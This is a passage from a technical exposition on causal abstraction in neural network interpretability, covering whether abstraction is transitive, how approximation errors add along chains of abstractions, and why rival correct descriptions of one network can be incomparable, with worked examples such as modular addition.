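Geiger and colleagues point out that much interpretability research permits only linear translations, which replace the variables with fixed weighted sums of them without losing information. Under this restriction, one description can abstract a second, and the second a third, without the first abstracting the third. A small example shows this. It has two inputs, s and t, which can be any real numbers, and each model has two intermediate variables.

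| Model | First variable | Second variable |
|---|---|---|
| L | x = s | y = t |
| M | U = s³ | V = t |
| H | P = s³ + t | Q = s³ − t |

M is a constructive abstraction of L without any translation, because U summarises x alone (as its cube) and V summarises y alone. For example, holding x at 2 corresponds to holding U at 8 and leaves V unaffected. H is an abstraction of M under a linear translation, because P = U + V and Q = U − V are weighted sums from which we can recover U and V. Both steps therefore meet the definition.

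H is not an abstraction of L under linear translation. A linear translation turns x and y into two new coordinates, and because P and Q need separate groups, each must depend on only one of them. Suppose P depends only on a = αx + βy, where α and β are fixed weights. Then P would be constant along any straight line where a is constant. But P is constant only along curves of the form x³ + y = c, and a straight line meets such a curve in at most three points, so no choice of weights works.

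The argument assumes that s and t are the same inputs in all three models. If we could also re-describe the inputs, we could match the first input of H with the cube root of s, and P would become s + t. The argument also depends on the range of the inputs. If s and t can only be 0 or 1, cubing changes nothing, so P is x + y and the chain holds.

The combined map from L to H is still an exact transformation, as the proof guarantees, but changing P while keeping Q fixed now moves the low-level state along a curve. If s = 2 and t = 0, then x = 2, y = 0, and P and Q are both 8. Keeping Q at 8, we can lower P to 0 only by setting x to about 1.59 (the cube root of 4) and y to −4, and to −8 only by setting x to 0 and y to −8. These three points are not on a straight line, so distributed alignment search, which looks for directions by rotating a layer, could not find an exact match for P.

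Constructive abstraction allows nonlinear steps like the cube, because it lets an analyst relabel a group's values by any rule. B1's test of whether H1 and H2 are equal is also nonlinear. The difficulty can arise whenever a first step applies a nonlinear function to the values and a second step takes weighted sums of the results. It does not arise if the second step only groups, drops or merges, as in the chain from the network to the table. One translation followed by two constructive abstractions is the same as one translation followed by a single constructive abstraction.

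Allowing every reversible re-description would also fix this example, since we can recover x and y from P and Q, but then nearly any algorithm would qualify. Someone who allows only linear translations should test the final algorithm directly on the network, even if every step towards it has passed. The steps also rarely hold exactly in trained networks, which is another reason to run the direct test.

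### Descriptions that abstract each other

One translation turns the model with D1 and D2 into the three-gate algorithm, and we can reverse it by setting D2 to 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal. The interventions also match one to one, so if we permit this translation, each model is an abstraction of the other. They are still different models, because D2 and B2 record different things.

Abstraction therefore behaves more like "at least as tall as" than like "greater than". Two different people can each be at least as tall as the other, whereas one of two different numbers is always greater. Mathematicians call a relation like "at least as tall as" a preorder, meaning that it is transitive and that everything stands in the relation to itself. Exact transformations meet the second requirement because, as Rubenstein and colleagues note, leaving a model unchanged is an exact transformation,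 and so is relabelling its variables. Abstraction under linear translation is not even a preorder, because it is not transitive.

Two models that abstract each other are at the same level of abstraction, and neither is privileged. Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* contrasts this case with a computer's hardware and the assembly code that runs on it. A model of the code is precise but omits hardware details, so we cannot recover the hardware model from it.

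If two models with finitely many states abstract each other, each is a translation of the other. Geiger and colleagues require the state map to reach every state of the high-level model. When this holds in both directions, the models have the same number of states, so neither map can merge two states into one. This argument does not extend to real-valued variables. The map x³ − x, for example, reaches every real number but sends −1, 0 and 1 all to 0.

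### Joining models end to end and side by side

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes through the ways they connect, to define abstraction in terms of queries. Queries are questions we can put to a model, such as what the output will be if we hold B1 at some value. In the paper, an upward abstraction maps low-level queries to high-level ones and may leave some out. It suits specific interventions, because many low-level changes can have the same high-level counterpart. A downward abstraction gives every high-level query a low-level counterpart.

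The paper proves that each kind of abstraction is closed under composition, meaning that if H abstracts M and M abstracts L in the same way, then H abstracts L in that way too. Both steps must use the same M with the same queries. For downward abstractions, every query about H then has a counterpart in M, which in turn has a counterpart in L. The paper also proves that constructive abstractions are a type of downward abstraction. Together, these results imply that constructive abstractions also compose, with the groups from the first step combining into larger groups in the second.

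Abstractions can also be combined side by side. If two networks have no connections between them and each has its own algorithm, the two algorithms together abstract the two networks together, since nothing done to one network affects the other. Most parts of a single network do affect each other, so for this case the paper introduces a stricter kind of abstraction, which requires each structural function of the high-level model to match a piece of the low-level model on its own. If every function matches, the whole high-level model abstracts the low-level one, because matched pieces stay matched when connected end to end or side by side.

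The example network meets this stricter requirement if we restrict each pair of units to the three values that permitted inputs produce. Confirming that the gate for B1 matches the connections from X1 and X2 to H1 and H2 takes four checks, one for each possible pair of values of X1 and X2. The gate for B2 takes another four. The gate for C matches everything from the first hidden layer to the output, and confirming this takes nine checks because each of the two pairs of units has three possible values. These seventeen checks replace thousands of interchange interventions on the whole network. The paper presents this notion as new and leaves open how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

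### Parts of parts

For components, there are no diagrams to join. The tests for components identify parts that make a difference to an activity, and making a difference is not transitive in general. This is why Craver's claim about components of components covers only "many contexts", even with irrelevant parts excluded.

The unit D, which we added to the first hidden layer earlier, shows how a component of a component can fail to be a component of the whole. D copies X1 and sends nothing to later units. Suppose the units H1, H2 and D together record which first pair the network received. D is a component of this activity, because H1 and H2 are both 0 on (0,0) and on (1,1), and only D distinguishes the two pairs. The recording is a component of answering the question, because the answer changes if the group records (1,0) instead of (0,0). But D is not a component of answering the question,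 because nothing that leads to the answer depends on it.

Craver could reply that the middle activity has changed between the two steps. The group contributes to the answer by registering whether the pair's symbols differ, and D is a component of recording the pair but not of this. The reply restores the chain in much the same way as the condition on exact transformations does. That condition requires both steps to use the same interventions on the middle model, and the reply requires them to concern the same activity of the middle part. But it also means that we can't say what the components of the group H1, H2 and D are until we have chosen the activity at the top. Someone who studies the group on its own may correctly list D as a component, while someone who studies how the network reaches its answer may correctly leave it out.

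## What happens to the errors when approximate abstractions are chained?

A chain of abstractions is exact if every step is exact and the steps cover the same interventions. Steps that start from a trained network are rarely exact, because training adjusts the weights until the answers are right and doesn't require the internal activations to match a researcher's algorithm. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, for example, the variable for the position of the right answer reached an IIA of 91% in the best layer of Llama-3.1. If someone then simplified that algorithm and the simpler version matched it 90% of the time, how well the simpler version described the network would depend on how the researchers measured the two errors and which interventions they tried.

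### Scoring an imperfect fit

IIA counts each match as 1 and each mismatch as 0 and averages over interventions, whereas *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) takes the largest error on any intervention. An algorithm that is completely wrong on one intervention in a hundred and right on the rest has an IIA of 99% but the worst possible score under the second measure. The average is easier to estimate from a sample, because being sure of the largest error requires checking every intervention.

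If the outputs are numbers or vary at random, the researcher also needs a measure of how far apart two results are. As Rischel and Weichwald describe it, a proposal by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern has the analyst choose a distance between outcomes, so an error of one degree can count for less than an error of ten. Rischel and Weichwald object that the analyst must then decide how much the new high-level variables matter before knowing whether they are any good. They prefer to compare the probability distributions that the two models predict under each intervention.

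Scores also differ in which interventions they include. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) propose causal abstraction error, the average mismatch over sampled interventions. Some of these interventions put random values into leftover low-level variables, those that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, because the algorithm implies they don't matter. The researchers compared more than thirty scores on simulated systems with known explanations. In six experiments with planted mistakes, only their score detected the mistakes in all six, while IIA detected them in two. In one experiment that IIA missed, a hidden path changed the answer only when two of the leftover variables took different values.

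This extra test can also be too strict. In the example network, K1 to K4 are the leftover group, and holding K1 at 1 can change the answer even though the three-gate algorithm is a correct abstraction. Méloux and colleagues avoid the problem in their own circuits by labelling such variables "internal" and exempting them from the test. The score therefore depends on how the analyst judges which leftover parts carry the computation and which should have no effect.

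### Two small errors that make a large one

A common way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, using P for the weights. It is 0 if the distributions are identical.

Rischel and Weichwald show that KL divergences can be misleading when approximate abstractions are chained. They describe a room with two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100, and a temperature scale that also runs from 1 to 100. In the full model, both units affect the temperature. A simpler model ignores the second unit, and the simplest ignores both. The table compares the models' predictions with both units set to 100 and gives the errors on Rischel and Weichwald's proposed measure.

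| Comparison | KL divergence | Rischel and Weichwald's error |
|---|---|---|
| Full model and one-unit model | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| One-unit model and no-unit model | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Full model and no-unit model, compared directly | 1.52 | 0.37 |

Each step has a fairly small KL divergence, but the divergence between the first and last models is more than twice the sum. The full model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, the one-unit model gives 17%, and the no-unit model gives about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01% for the last figure, but its formulas give 1.2%.)

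We can see where the extra error comes from by splitting the direct comparison into two terms. If P, Q and R are the predictions of the full, one-unit and no-unit models, then

KL(P, R) = KL(P, Q) + Σ P(x) · ln(Q(x) / R(x))

The last term contains the same logarithms as KL(Q, R) but weights them by P instead of Q, so KL(Q, R) measured the error of the second step under the wrong probabilities. The logarithms average 0.39 when weighted by the one-unit model and 1.30 when weighted by the full model. The second average is higher because the step to the no-unit model is worst at the higher temperatures, and the full model gives those temperatures much more probability than the one-unit model does.

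The direct error, from the original model to the final one, can be infinite even when both step errors are arbitrarily small. Suppose the temperature can be any positive whole number x, and the original model gives it a probability proportional to 1/x², the middle model 1/x³ and the final model 1/2ˣ. The logarithm of the ratio between the middle and final models grows roughly in proportion to x. Weighted by the middle model, it gives terms like x/x³ = 1/x², which have a finite sum. Weighted by the original model, it gives terms like x/x² = 1/x, whose sum is infinite, so the direct error is infinite too. Rischel and Weichwald then blend the original and final distributions with more and more of the middle one, which makes both step errors arbitrarily small but leaves the direct error infinite. If the temperature has only finitely many possible values, the direct error is finite, but they can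 still make it exceed any number.

### Two properties that make errors add

Rischel and Weichwald's measure uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose one of two models and then draw a result from the chosen model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is how much information the result gives about the coin toss, and the distance is its square root. The error of an abstraction is the largest such distance over all interventions on the high-level model.

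When approximate abstractions are chained, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps, provided they are all measured with the same distance on the high-level model's variables. Take a low-level model L, a middle model M and a high-level model H. For one intervention, let P be the result in H, Q the result in M translated into H's variables, and R the result in L translated first into M's variables and then into H's. By the triangle inequality, the distance from P to R is at most the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R.

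1. The distance from P to R is at most the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. This is the triangle inequality.
2. The distance from P to Q is at most the error of the step from M to H.
3. Q and R come from applying the same map to M's result and to L's translated result. Applying the same map to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart, so the distance from Q to R is at most the error of the step from L to M.

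The argument needs both the triangle inequality and the property that maps never increase distances between distributions. KL divergence has only the second property. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, satisfies the triangle inequality, but some maps increase it. If two outcomes are 1 unit apart in M and the map to H places them 2 units apart, an error of 1 in the first step becomes an error of 2 in H. Rischel and Weichwald point out that researchers can prevent this by allowing only maps that never increase distances between outcomes.

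Mean squared error, which the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues uses for the indirect-object task, also violates the triangle inequality. If two steps each overshoot by 1, their squared errors add up to 2, but the total overshoot is 2 and its squared error is 4. Taking the square root of each error before adding solves the problem, as it does for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The sum is an upper limit, so the real error of a chain can be much smaller. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives a case in which the first and last models are identical and the middle one differs from both, so each step has an error but the whole chain has none. The paper also shows that a model with only one possible value has zero error on the usual measure of consistency, because it makes no prediction that could be wrong. A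 low error at the end of a chain is therefore of little use unless the final model still makes the distinctions that researchers care about.

### What a good distance does not fix

Zennaro and colleagues prove that errors add along a chain of abstractions for all four measures they study. They also prove that two other shortcuts, which concern the variables within a single abstraction, fail. Méloux and colleagues criticize this earlier framework for not preserving the compositionality of valid abstractions, but their criticism applies to these two shortcuts and not to chains.

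One shortcut is to test whether a high-level model gets the effect of X on Y and the effect of Y on Z right, and then assume that it gets the effect of X on Z right too. Suppose X is a coin flip, Y copies X, and Z is 1 if X and Y are equal. If we hold Y at 1, X is still random, so Z is 1 half the time. A high-level model in which Y copies X and Z is a separate coin flip therefore predicts the right probabilities for both tests. But if we hold X at 1, Y becomes 1 and Z is always 1, whereas the high-level model still predicts that Z is 1 half the time. Comparing the models run by run, as IIA does, would expose this mistake, because when we hold Y at 1, the real Z equals X in every run and the high-level model's Z doesn't.

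The other shortcut is to test interventions on single variables and assume that the abstraction also holds under joint interventions. This assumption can fail even when researchers compare individual runs. In a network with two copies of a circuit, tests that remove one copy at a time fit a high-level model in which neither copy matters, but removing both makes the network fail.

Joint tests take a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of high-level variables. Zennaro and colleagues' full set of tests pairs every group of variables to intervene on with every non-overlapping group to observe, which makes 1,932 pairs for the seven variables of the three-gate algorithm. They suggest testing only the pairs that matter for the task, for instance by intervening on the direct causes of each variable.

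### Adding up interchange scores

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for IIA. Suppose M matches the network on 90% of interventions, and H matches M on 90% of the corresponding interventions. H can disagree with the network only where at least one of the steps fails. Each step fails on 10% of interventions, so H fails on at most 20%, and its IIA is at least 80%. In general,

IIA of the chain ≥ 100% − (sum of the steps' miss rates)

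Ten chained steps that are each 95% accurate guarantee only 50% accuracy overall, because in the worst case their failure rates add up. That is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, and twenty such steps guarantee nothing. This bound holds whether or not the steps fail independently. If they did fail independently, and no two failures cancelled out, two steps at 90% would give 81% and ten steps at 95% would give about 60%. On a yes-or-no question, if two steps fail on exactly the same interventions, their errors cancel out and the chain is 100% accurate.

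Méloux and colleagues prove a more general version for their score. They measure each miss by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the network and the algorithm are deterministic, this distance is 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they don't. A score that includes only interchange interventions and final outputs then equals the miss rate, so their result covers IIA. They also extend the result to KL divergence when the ratios between the probabilities in the second step are bounded. This adds a correction to the sum of the steps, but they think the conclusion still holds. For the air conditioners, however, the correction could be as large as 2.0, more than three times the sum, and the actual divergence exceeds the sum by 0.91.

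### When the interventions do not match

The rule for IIA requires the test of the step from M to H to use the interventions that the first step passes up to M, in the same proportions. Méloux and colleagues state this as an explicit assumption of their proof.

Adding up the errors of each step can badly underestimate the error of the whole chain if the steps are tested on different distributions of inputs. The three-gate algorithm matches the example network on every interchange intervention, so the first step has an IIA of 100%. Suppose someone then shortens the algorithm to "answer yes if the first pair matches". The short version agrees with the three-gate algorithm exactly when the second pair matches. If that happens in 90% of the second step's test cases, the second step scores 90%, and adding the errors would suggest that the short version matches the network at least 90% of the time.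 But if the first step used all sixteen inputs equally often, the second pair matches in only half of those cases, so the short version agrees with the network on only 50% of them.

This is the same mistake as in the air-conditioner example, where the second step looked good because its test gave little weight to the cases it got wrong. Here, cases with a differing second pair are five times as common in the first step's tests as in the second's, so the second step's miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. More generally, the second step's miss rate can grow at most k-fold if no intervention is more than k times as common among those passed up to it as among those it was tested on. There is no such limit if the first step passes up a kind of intervention that the second step's tests never included.

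The condition can fail even if both researchers sample evenly. Two of the three permitted pairs of values for H1 and H2 mean "different", so a researcher who picks evenly among the three will make the first pair count as "different" two-thirds of the time. One who works with the three-gate algorithm and sets B1 to 0 or 1 equally often will do so only half the time. Méloux and colleagues note that even sampling satisfies the condition if every high-level value has the same number of low-level counterparts, which is not the case here.

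Rischel and Weichwald don't need to match proportions, because their error covers the worst intervention. But the analyst must still specify how each high-level intervention happens at the low level, including how likely each way of doing it is. In their example, a model that uses total cholesterol can have a small error if doctors change the total only through diets that have similar effects on LDL and HDL, but the error is larger if any diet is allowed. An abstraction error therefore depends on the way of intervening as well as on the two models, so errors that assume different ways of intervening can't simply be added.

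### Measured chains

Published interpretability experiments such as those by Geiger, Wu and colleagues and by Mueller and colleagues score algorithms directly against a network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested both the three-gate algorithm and a shorter version without B2, but compared each directly with the network. Removing B2 also adds no error as long as nobody intervenes on it. Their results therefore do not test how two measured errors combine.

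Méloux and colleagues compare simulations of a computer chip, the MOS 6502, at the level of its transistors, its logic gates and its instructions. They score all three pairings, including the direct one from transistors to instructions. The three simulations share the same register values, so the maps between them are almost the identity and discard very little. The experiment shows that researchers can score every link of a chain as well as the whole, but it gives little evidence about how errors build up in a neural network, where each step usually merges values or drops variables.

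### How many interventions are enough

An IIA score is estimated from a sample of interventions, so it has sampling error. A score of 91% from 100 independent interventions, for example, has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Even if an algorithm passes all of 30 randomly chosen interventions, its true miss rate could be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to pass about 300 without a miss to bring that limit down to 1%.

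Méloux and colleagues found that around 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the wrong explanations in their benchmark. Most of those explanations were wrong in many cases, and rarer mistakes take longer to find. They showed this with a transformer whose weights a compiler had written to rank the numbers in a list. The wrong explanation gave the smallest number the highest rank instead of the lowest, but only when it came first, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. They calculated that finding the mistake 95% of the time would take about 2.5ℓ interventions, and their experiments with lists of 2 to 15 numbers closely matched this trend. The number of interventions needed depended on how rare the mistake was and not on the size of the transformer.

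These calculations assume that researchers test an explanation on fresh interventions. So they do not apply to Geiger, Wu and colleagues' rotation scores, which were computed on the same data used to find the rotation.

Because of sampling error, a long chain needs more tests than a direct comparison. Suppose we want to be 95% confident that a final algorithm matches a network on at least 90% of interventions. Tested directly against the network, the algorithm has to pass 29 interventions without a miss. If we instead use a chain of ten steps and divide the permitted errors and the risk of a false conclusion equally among them, each step has to pass 528 without a miss, or 5,280 in total. A chain can still be worth using if other researchers have already tested its steps on matching interventions, or if nobody can run the final algorithm against the network.

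## Must two correct high-level descriptions of one network fit on the same ladder?

Two correct high-level descriptions of a network need not fit on the same ladder. People who rank descriptions by level often picture this ladder with the network's weights at the bottom and a short statement of its algorithm near the top. Two descriptions can both be on it only if at least one is an abstraction of the other. Otherwise they are incomparable. Even the three-gate algorithm has two correct simplifications that are incomparable.

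### The smallest branch

The three-gate algorithm records in B1 whether the first pair matches and in B2 whether the second pair does. One researcher might drop B2, leaving a "B1 model" that computes its output from B1 and the inputs A3 and A4. Another might drop B1, leaving a "B2 model". Dropping a variable gives a constructive abstraction, and constructive abstraction is transitive, so both models are abstractions of the algorithm and of the network.

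Neither model abstracts the other. Their inputs and outputs already correspond to each other, so B1 is the only variable in its model that could stand for B2. But B1 is 1 on both (0,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,1), while B2 is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, so B2 is not a function of B1. Interventions on the two variables also have different effects, since the answer depends only on the first pair if we hold B2 fixed and only on the second pair if we hold B1 fixed.

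This argument depends on matching A1 in one model with A1 in the other. Geiger and colleagues let the analyst choose the groups and maps, so we could match A1 and A2 with A3 and A4 instead. The B1 model would then be the B2 model under new names, and each would abstract the other. The definition allows this, but A1 and A3 stand for different units, so the renaming changes how the model describes the network. We therefore have to keep the inputs and outputs fixed when we compare two descriptions of one network. We also need some limit on the maps, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a perfect match always exists when the maps are unrestricted.

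### The shape of the ordering

| Description | Intermediate variables | Which of the others it abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Example network | H1 to H4, K1 to K4 | None |
| Three-gate algorithm | B1, B2 | The network |
| B1 model | B1 | The network and the algorithm |
| B2 model | B2 | The network and the algorithm |
| Input-output table | None | All four |

If we draw these five descriptions with the more abstract ones higher up, they form a diamond on a stalk. The network is at the bottom because the other four are abstractions of it. The path splits above the three-gate algorithm, and the two branches meet again at the input-output table.

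The table is above every description that keeps the four inputs and the answer, but it isn't above a model with only A1, A2 and B1, which leaves out the answer. A more abstract description than the table is also possible, since we could merge the values of each input pair into "same" and "different" and still predict the answer.

Longer algorithms have many more incomparable descriptions. Suppose an algorithm compares ten separate pairs and has one variable for each comparison. Choosing which variables to keep gives 1,024 models. Of these, 252 keep exactly five variables, and no two of those 252 are comparable. The number of variables therefore doesn't determine which of two descriptions is more abstract. A model with one of the ten variables is more abstract than a model with five of them only if the five include that one.

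### What two branches have in common

A common refinement of two descriptions is a third description that both of them abstract. The network itself always qualifies, so the useful question is whether there is a simpler one. For the B1 and B2 models, the three-gate algorithm is a simpler common refinement, with seven variables compared with the network's thirteen. It exists because B1 and B2 correspond to separate groups of units and because the algorithm also predicts what happens when we intervene on both groups at once.

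If two descriptions summarise the same variable, a common refinement may be no simpler than the variable itself. Suppose a network adds two numbers from 0 to 5 and wraps around at 6, so that 4 + 5 gives 3. One description records only whether the answer is even, and another only its remainder after division by 3. They are incomparable, because 0 and 2 are both even but have different remainders, while 0 and 3 have the same remainder but only 0 is even. A common refinement has to record both facts, which together identify the answer completely. For example, 4 is the only even answer with remainder 1. If the network wrapped around at 12 instead, the two facts would not distinguish 4 from 10, so the common refinement would still be simpler than the full answer.

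Two descriptions may have no simple common refinement even when they cover separate groups of units. If a network has two copies of a circuit, one description may correctly state that the network still works without the first copy, and another that it still works without the second, but researchers can't combine them until they have tested the network with both copies removed.

### Counting rival explanations

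*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* measures how many explanations pass the usual tests. It treats two explanations as incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same method but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The researchers trained networks so small that they could check a very large number of candidate explanations. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, learned XOR, which is 1 when the two inputs differ.

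Starting with subgraphs, they ran each one with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the data. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND, that matched how each unit's activation varied with its inputs. Each subgraph allowed about 536 consistent sets of gates on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. When they started with algorithms instead, they tried only two and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to units with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

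The researchers repeated this with different random starting weights and with hidden layers of two to five units. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with subgraphs and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted subgraph. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 subgraphs that reproduced their output.

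These results show that the usual tests don't single out one explanation. They are weaker evidence for incomparable abstractions, because the counts mix several kinds of difference:

- Some of the 85 subgraphs may contain others, and a subgraph and a smaller one inside it need not disagree about the algorithm.
- The researchers matched gates to activations on ordinary inputs, without interventions, so many of the 45,543 interpretations might fail an interchange test.
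- The 159 matches did pass interchange tests, but some may locate the same variable in two places. If a network copies a value from one layer to the next, both locations are correct, and a model that lists both copies is a common refinement.

The paper treats explanations that give different locations as conflicting because they imply different causal pathways. That is reasonable if an explanation claims to give the only location, but not if it claims to give one of several.

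### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps around at some number n, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Researchers have studied small networks trained on this task for years and have disagreed about the algorithm they learn. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount the history in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer places each number on several circles and adds angles, an algorithm later known as the clock. Each circle has a frequency, which sets how far apart successive numbers lie on it. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then changed the attention and other training settings and found a different algorithm, the pizza, which treats the two positions as arrows and adds them. They also reported finding both algorithms in one network.

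The two algorithms keep different information. On a twelve-hour dial, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 both make 6, so the clock algorithm gives them the same position. The pizza algorithm gives them arrows that point the same way but have lengths of 1.73 and 2. The numbers 0 and 6 are opposite each other on the dial, as are 1 and 7, so the arrows in each pair cancel and the pizza algorithm puts both pairs at the centre of the circle. The clock algorithm gives the two pairs different positions, because their sums are 6 and 8. Neither algorithm's position determines the other's on this dial, so the two descriptions are incomparable.

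With an odd n, such as the 59 used in many experiments, no two numbers are exactly opposite. The pizza position then determines the sum, and we could get the clock position by merging all the pizza positions that have the same sum. But merging is safe only if the rest of the network doesn't use the arrow's length. In trained networks of this kind, the final scores depend on how far apart the two inputs are, and the arrow's length encodes that distance.

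McCracken and colleagues argue that both algorithms follow one template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary Chinese Remainder Theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a trained network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of neighbouring positions on its circle, and the right answer lies where the sets overlap. For n = 59, their formula gives a 90% chance that five randomly chosen frequencies put the right answer ahead of every wrong one by more than a tenth of the highest possible score. In their experiments, the number of frequencies a network learned grew with the logarithm of n. When they replaced neurons with fitted curves that follow the template, the networks stayed fully accurate for most training settings.

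If the template is correct, it is a common upper bound, meaning a description that abstracts both algorithms, but that doesn't make the algorithms comparable. The input-output table is already a common upper bound for any two descriptions that keep the network's behaviour, yet the B1 and B2 models beneath it remain incomparable. Vaguer descriptions also tend to cover more networks. Sun and Toneva measure this with interpretive compression, which is how different the implementations of one interpretation can be. It is largest for a model that goes from input to output in one step, because any circuit for the task implements that model.

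The template does better than the table because it predicts how many frequencies a network needs and when each neuron will be active. McCracken and colleagues also found that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding does not fit the predicted frequency count, because it learns all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. But fitting curves to neurons tests only a description of the neurons. To show that the template is a causal abstraction, researchers would have to replace the set that one frequency picks out on one input with the set it picks out on another, and check that the answer changes as the template predicts.

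*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) goes further and argues that the clock was a misreading. The paper examines the signals that the first layer of neurons receives in two of Zhong's networks, one labelled clock and the other pizza. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc expected from the pizza algorithm. The team then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. The designs that supposedly produce clocks and pizzas had almost the same distribution of pairs. The distance between the two distributions was about 0.02, while their distances from the distribution for a simpler network without attention were 0.10 and 0.12.

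If they are right, one branch disappears because it was wrong, a result the template could not have produced. But this evidence is about the first layer. McCracken and colleagues found that some neurons in later layers of deeper transformers respond directly to the sum of the two inputs, as in the clock. The pizza may describe an early stage of such a network and the clock a later one. A model that computes the pizza's variable and then the clock's would then be a common refinement of both.

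### Adding criteria until one is left

One response to rival explanations is to make the tests stricter. Two explanations that pass the same tests can still predict different results for an intervention nobody has tried, which matters to anyone who plans to change the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network has two parallel pathways and either is enough to produce the behavior. Faithfulness alone can't distinguish between them, but adding interventions on single components leaves only one explanation.

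Preferring simple explanations doesn't work as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* questions whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node, and in its experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. The paper suggests requiring a causal justification for every part an explanation leaves out.

But the B1 and B2 models are both correct, so both pass any test of correctness. Choosing a single description requires a further preference, for example for the common refinement over its simplifications. That would favour the three-gate algorithm, but without a stopping point it would also favour the network over the algorithm, leaving us with no abstraction.

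### Choosing by purpose

A second response is to accept several descriptions and use whichever suits the task. Someone who wants to change how the example network treats the first pair needs B1, whose predictions are exact, and can ignore B2.

A less accurate description can even be better for some purposes. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches the three-gate algorithm except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit perfectly. The ordinary algorithm fits slightly worse, but it lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair, and it may be more useful for prediction because it is simpler.

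Judging a description by its purpose risks excusing a misleading one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* recounts a dispute over distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues objected that its interventions can switch on pathways that are normally dormant, so the explanation may misrepresent how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied in part that the explanation still lets researchers predict and control the network. That is a good defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the network does without intervention.

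### Different algorithms for different inputs

Rival descriptions may also each be right about some inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested this on GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. They tried seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable that stood for one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

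Suppose the network is adding 3 + 4 + 5, and researchers replace the sum of the first two numbers with 8, its value in 6 + 2 + 1. If the network adds those two numbers first, it should answer 13. If it adds the last two first, replacing their sum with 3 should make it answer 6. In the early layers, the researchers could locate each number separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the total. In the layers between, every high-level description except the one for the total was only partly accurate.

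They then combined the models by dividing up the inputs. For each model, they tested every swap between two inputs and looked for the largest set of inputs on which the model reached a chosen IIA. They assigned the largest of these sets to its model and repeated the procedure with the remaining inputs. Any inputs that no informative model could handle went to the model for the total, which fits any network that adds correctly, however it does so. They called the share of inputs covered by the other models the strength of the combined hypothesis.

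At layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single models did when the required IIA was high. The clearest figures come from a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated 64 short logical expressions. At a required IIA of 100%, one combination covered 75% of the inputs, while each model in it covered at most half alone. Another combination covered 88%, while each model in it covered less than half. At a required IIA of 80%, single models already covered every input.

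These gains come partly from the method. The researchers used the same swaps to choose each model's inputs and to score it, and they scored only swaps between inputs in the same region. The procedure also returns a list of inputs, so someone would still have to find what the inputs in a region have in common before predicting which algorithm applies to a new one. Researchers can test every input when there are 64 or 1,000, but not when the inputs are ordinary text.

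Dividing the inputs between models works best when each model fails on some inputs. If two models both fit an input, the procedure assigns that input to whichever model it picks first. B1 and B2 both fit all sixteen inputs of the example network, so no division of the inputs could separate them.

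## What stops any algorithm from counting as an abstraction of any network?

Levels of abstraction allow a network to have several correct high-level descriptions, but they mean little if nearly every description is correct. If abstraction under translation permits every reversible re-description, then nearly every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of nearly every network that solves it. Calling the three-gate algorithm an abstraction of a network would then tell us only that the network answers correctly, because we could say the same of nearly any other algorithm that solves the task.

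### An older version of the problem

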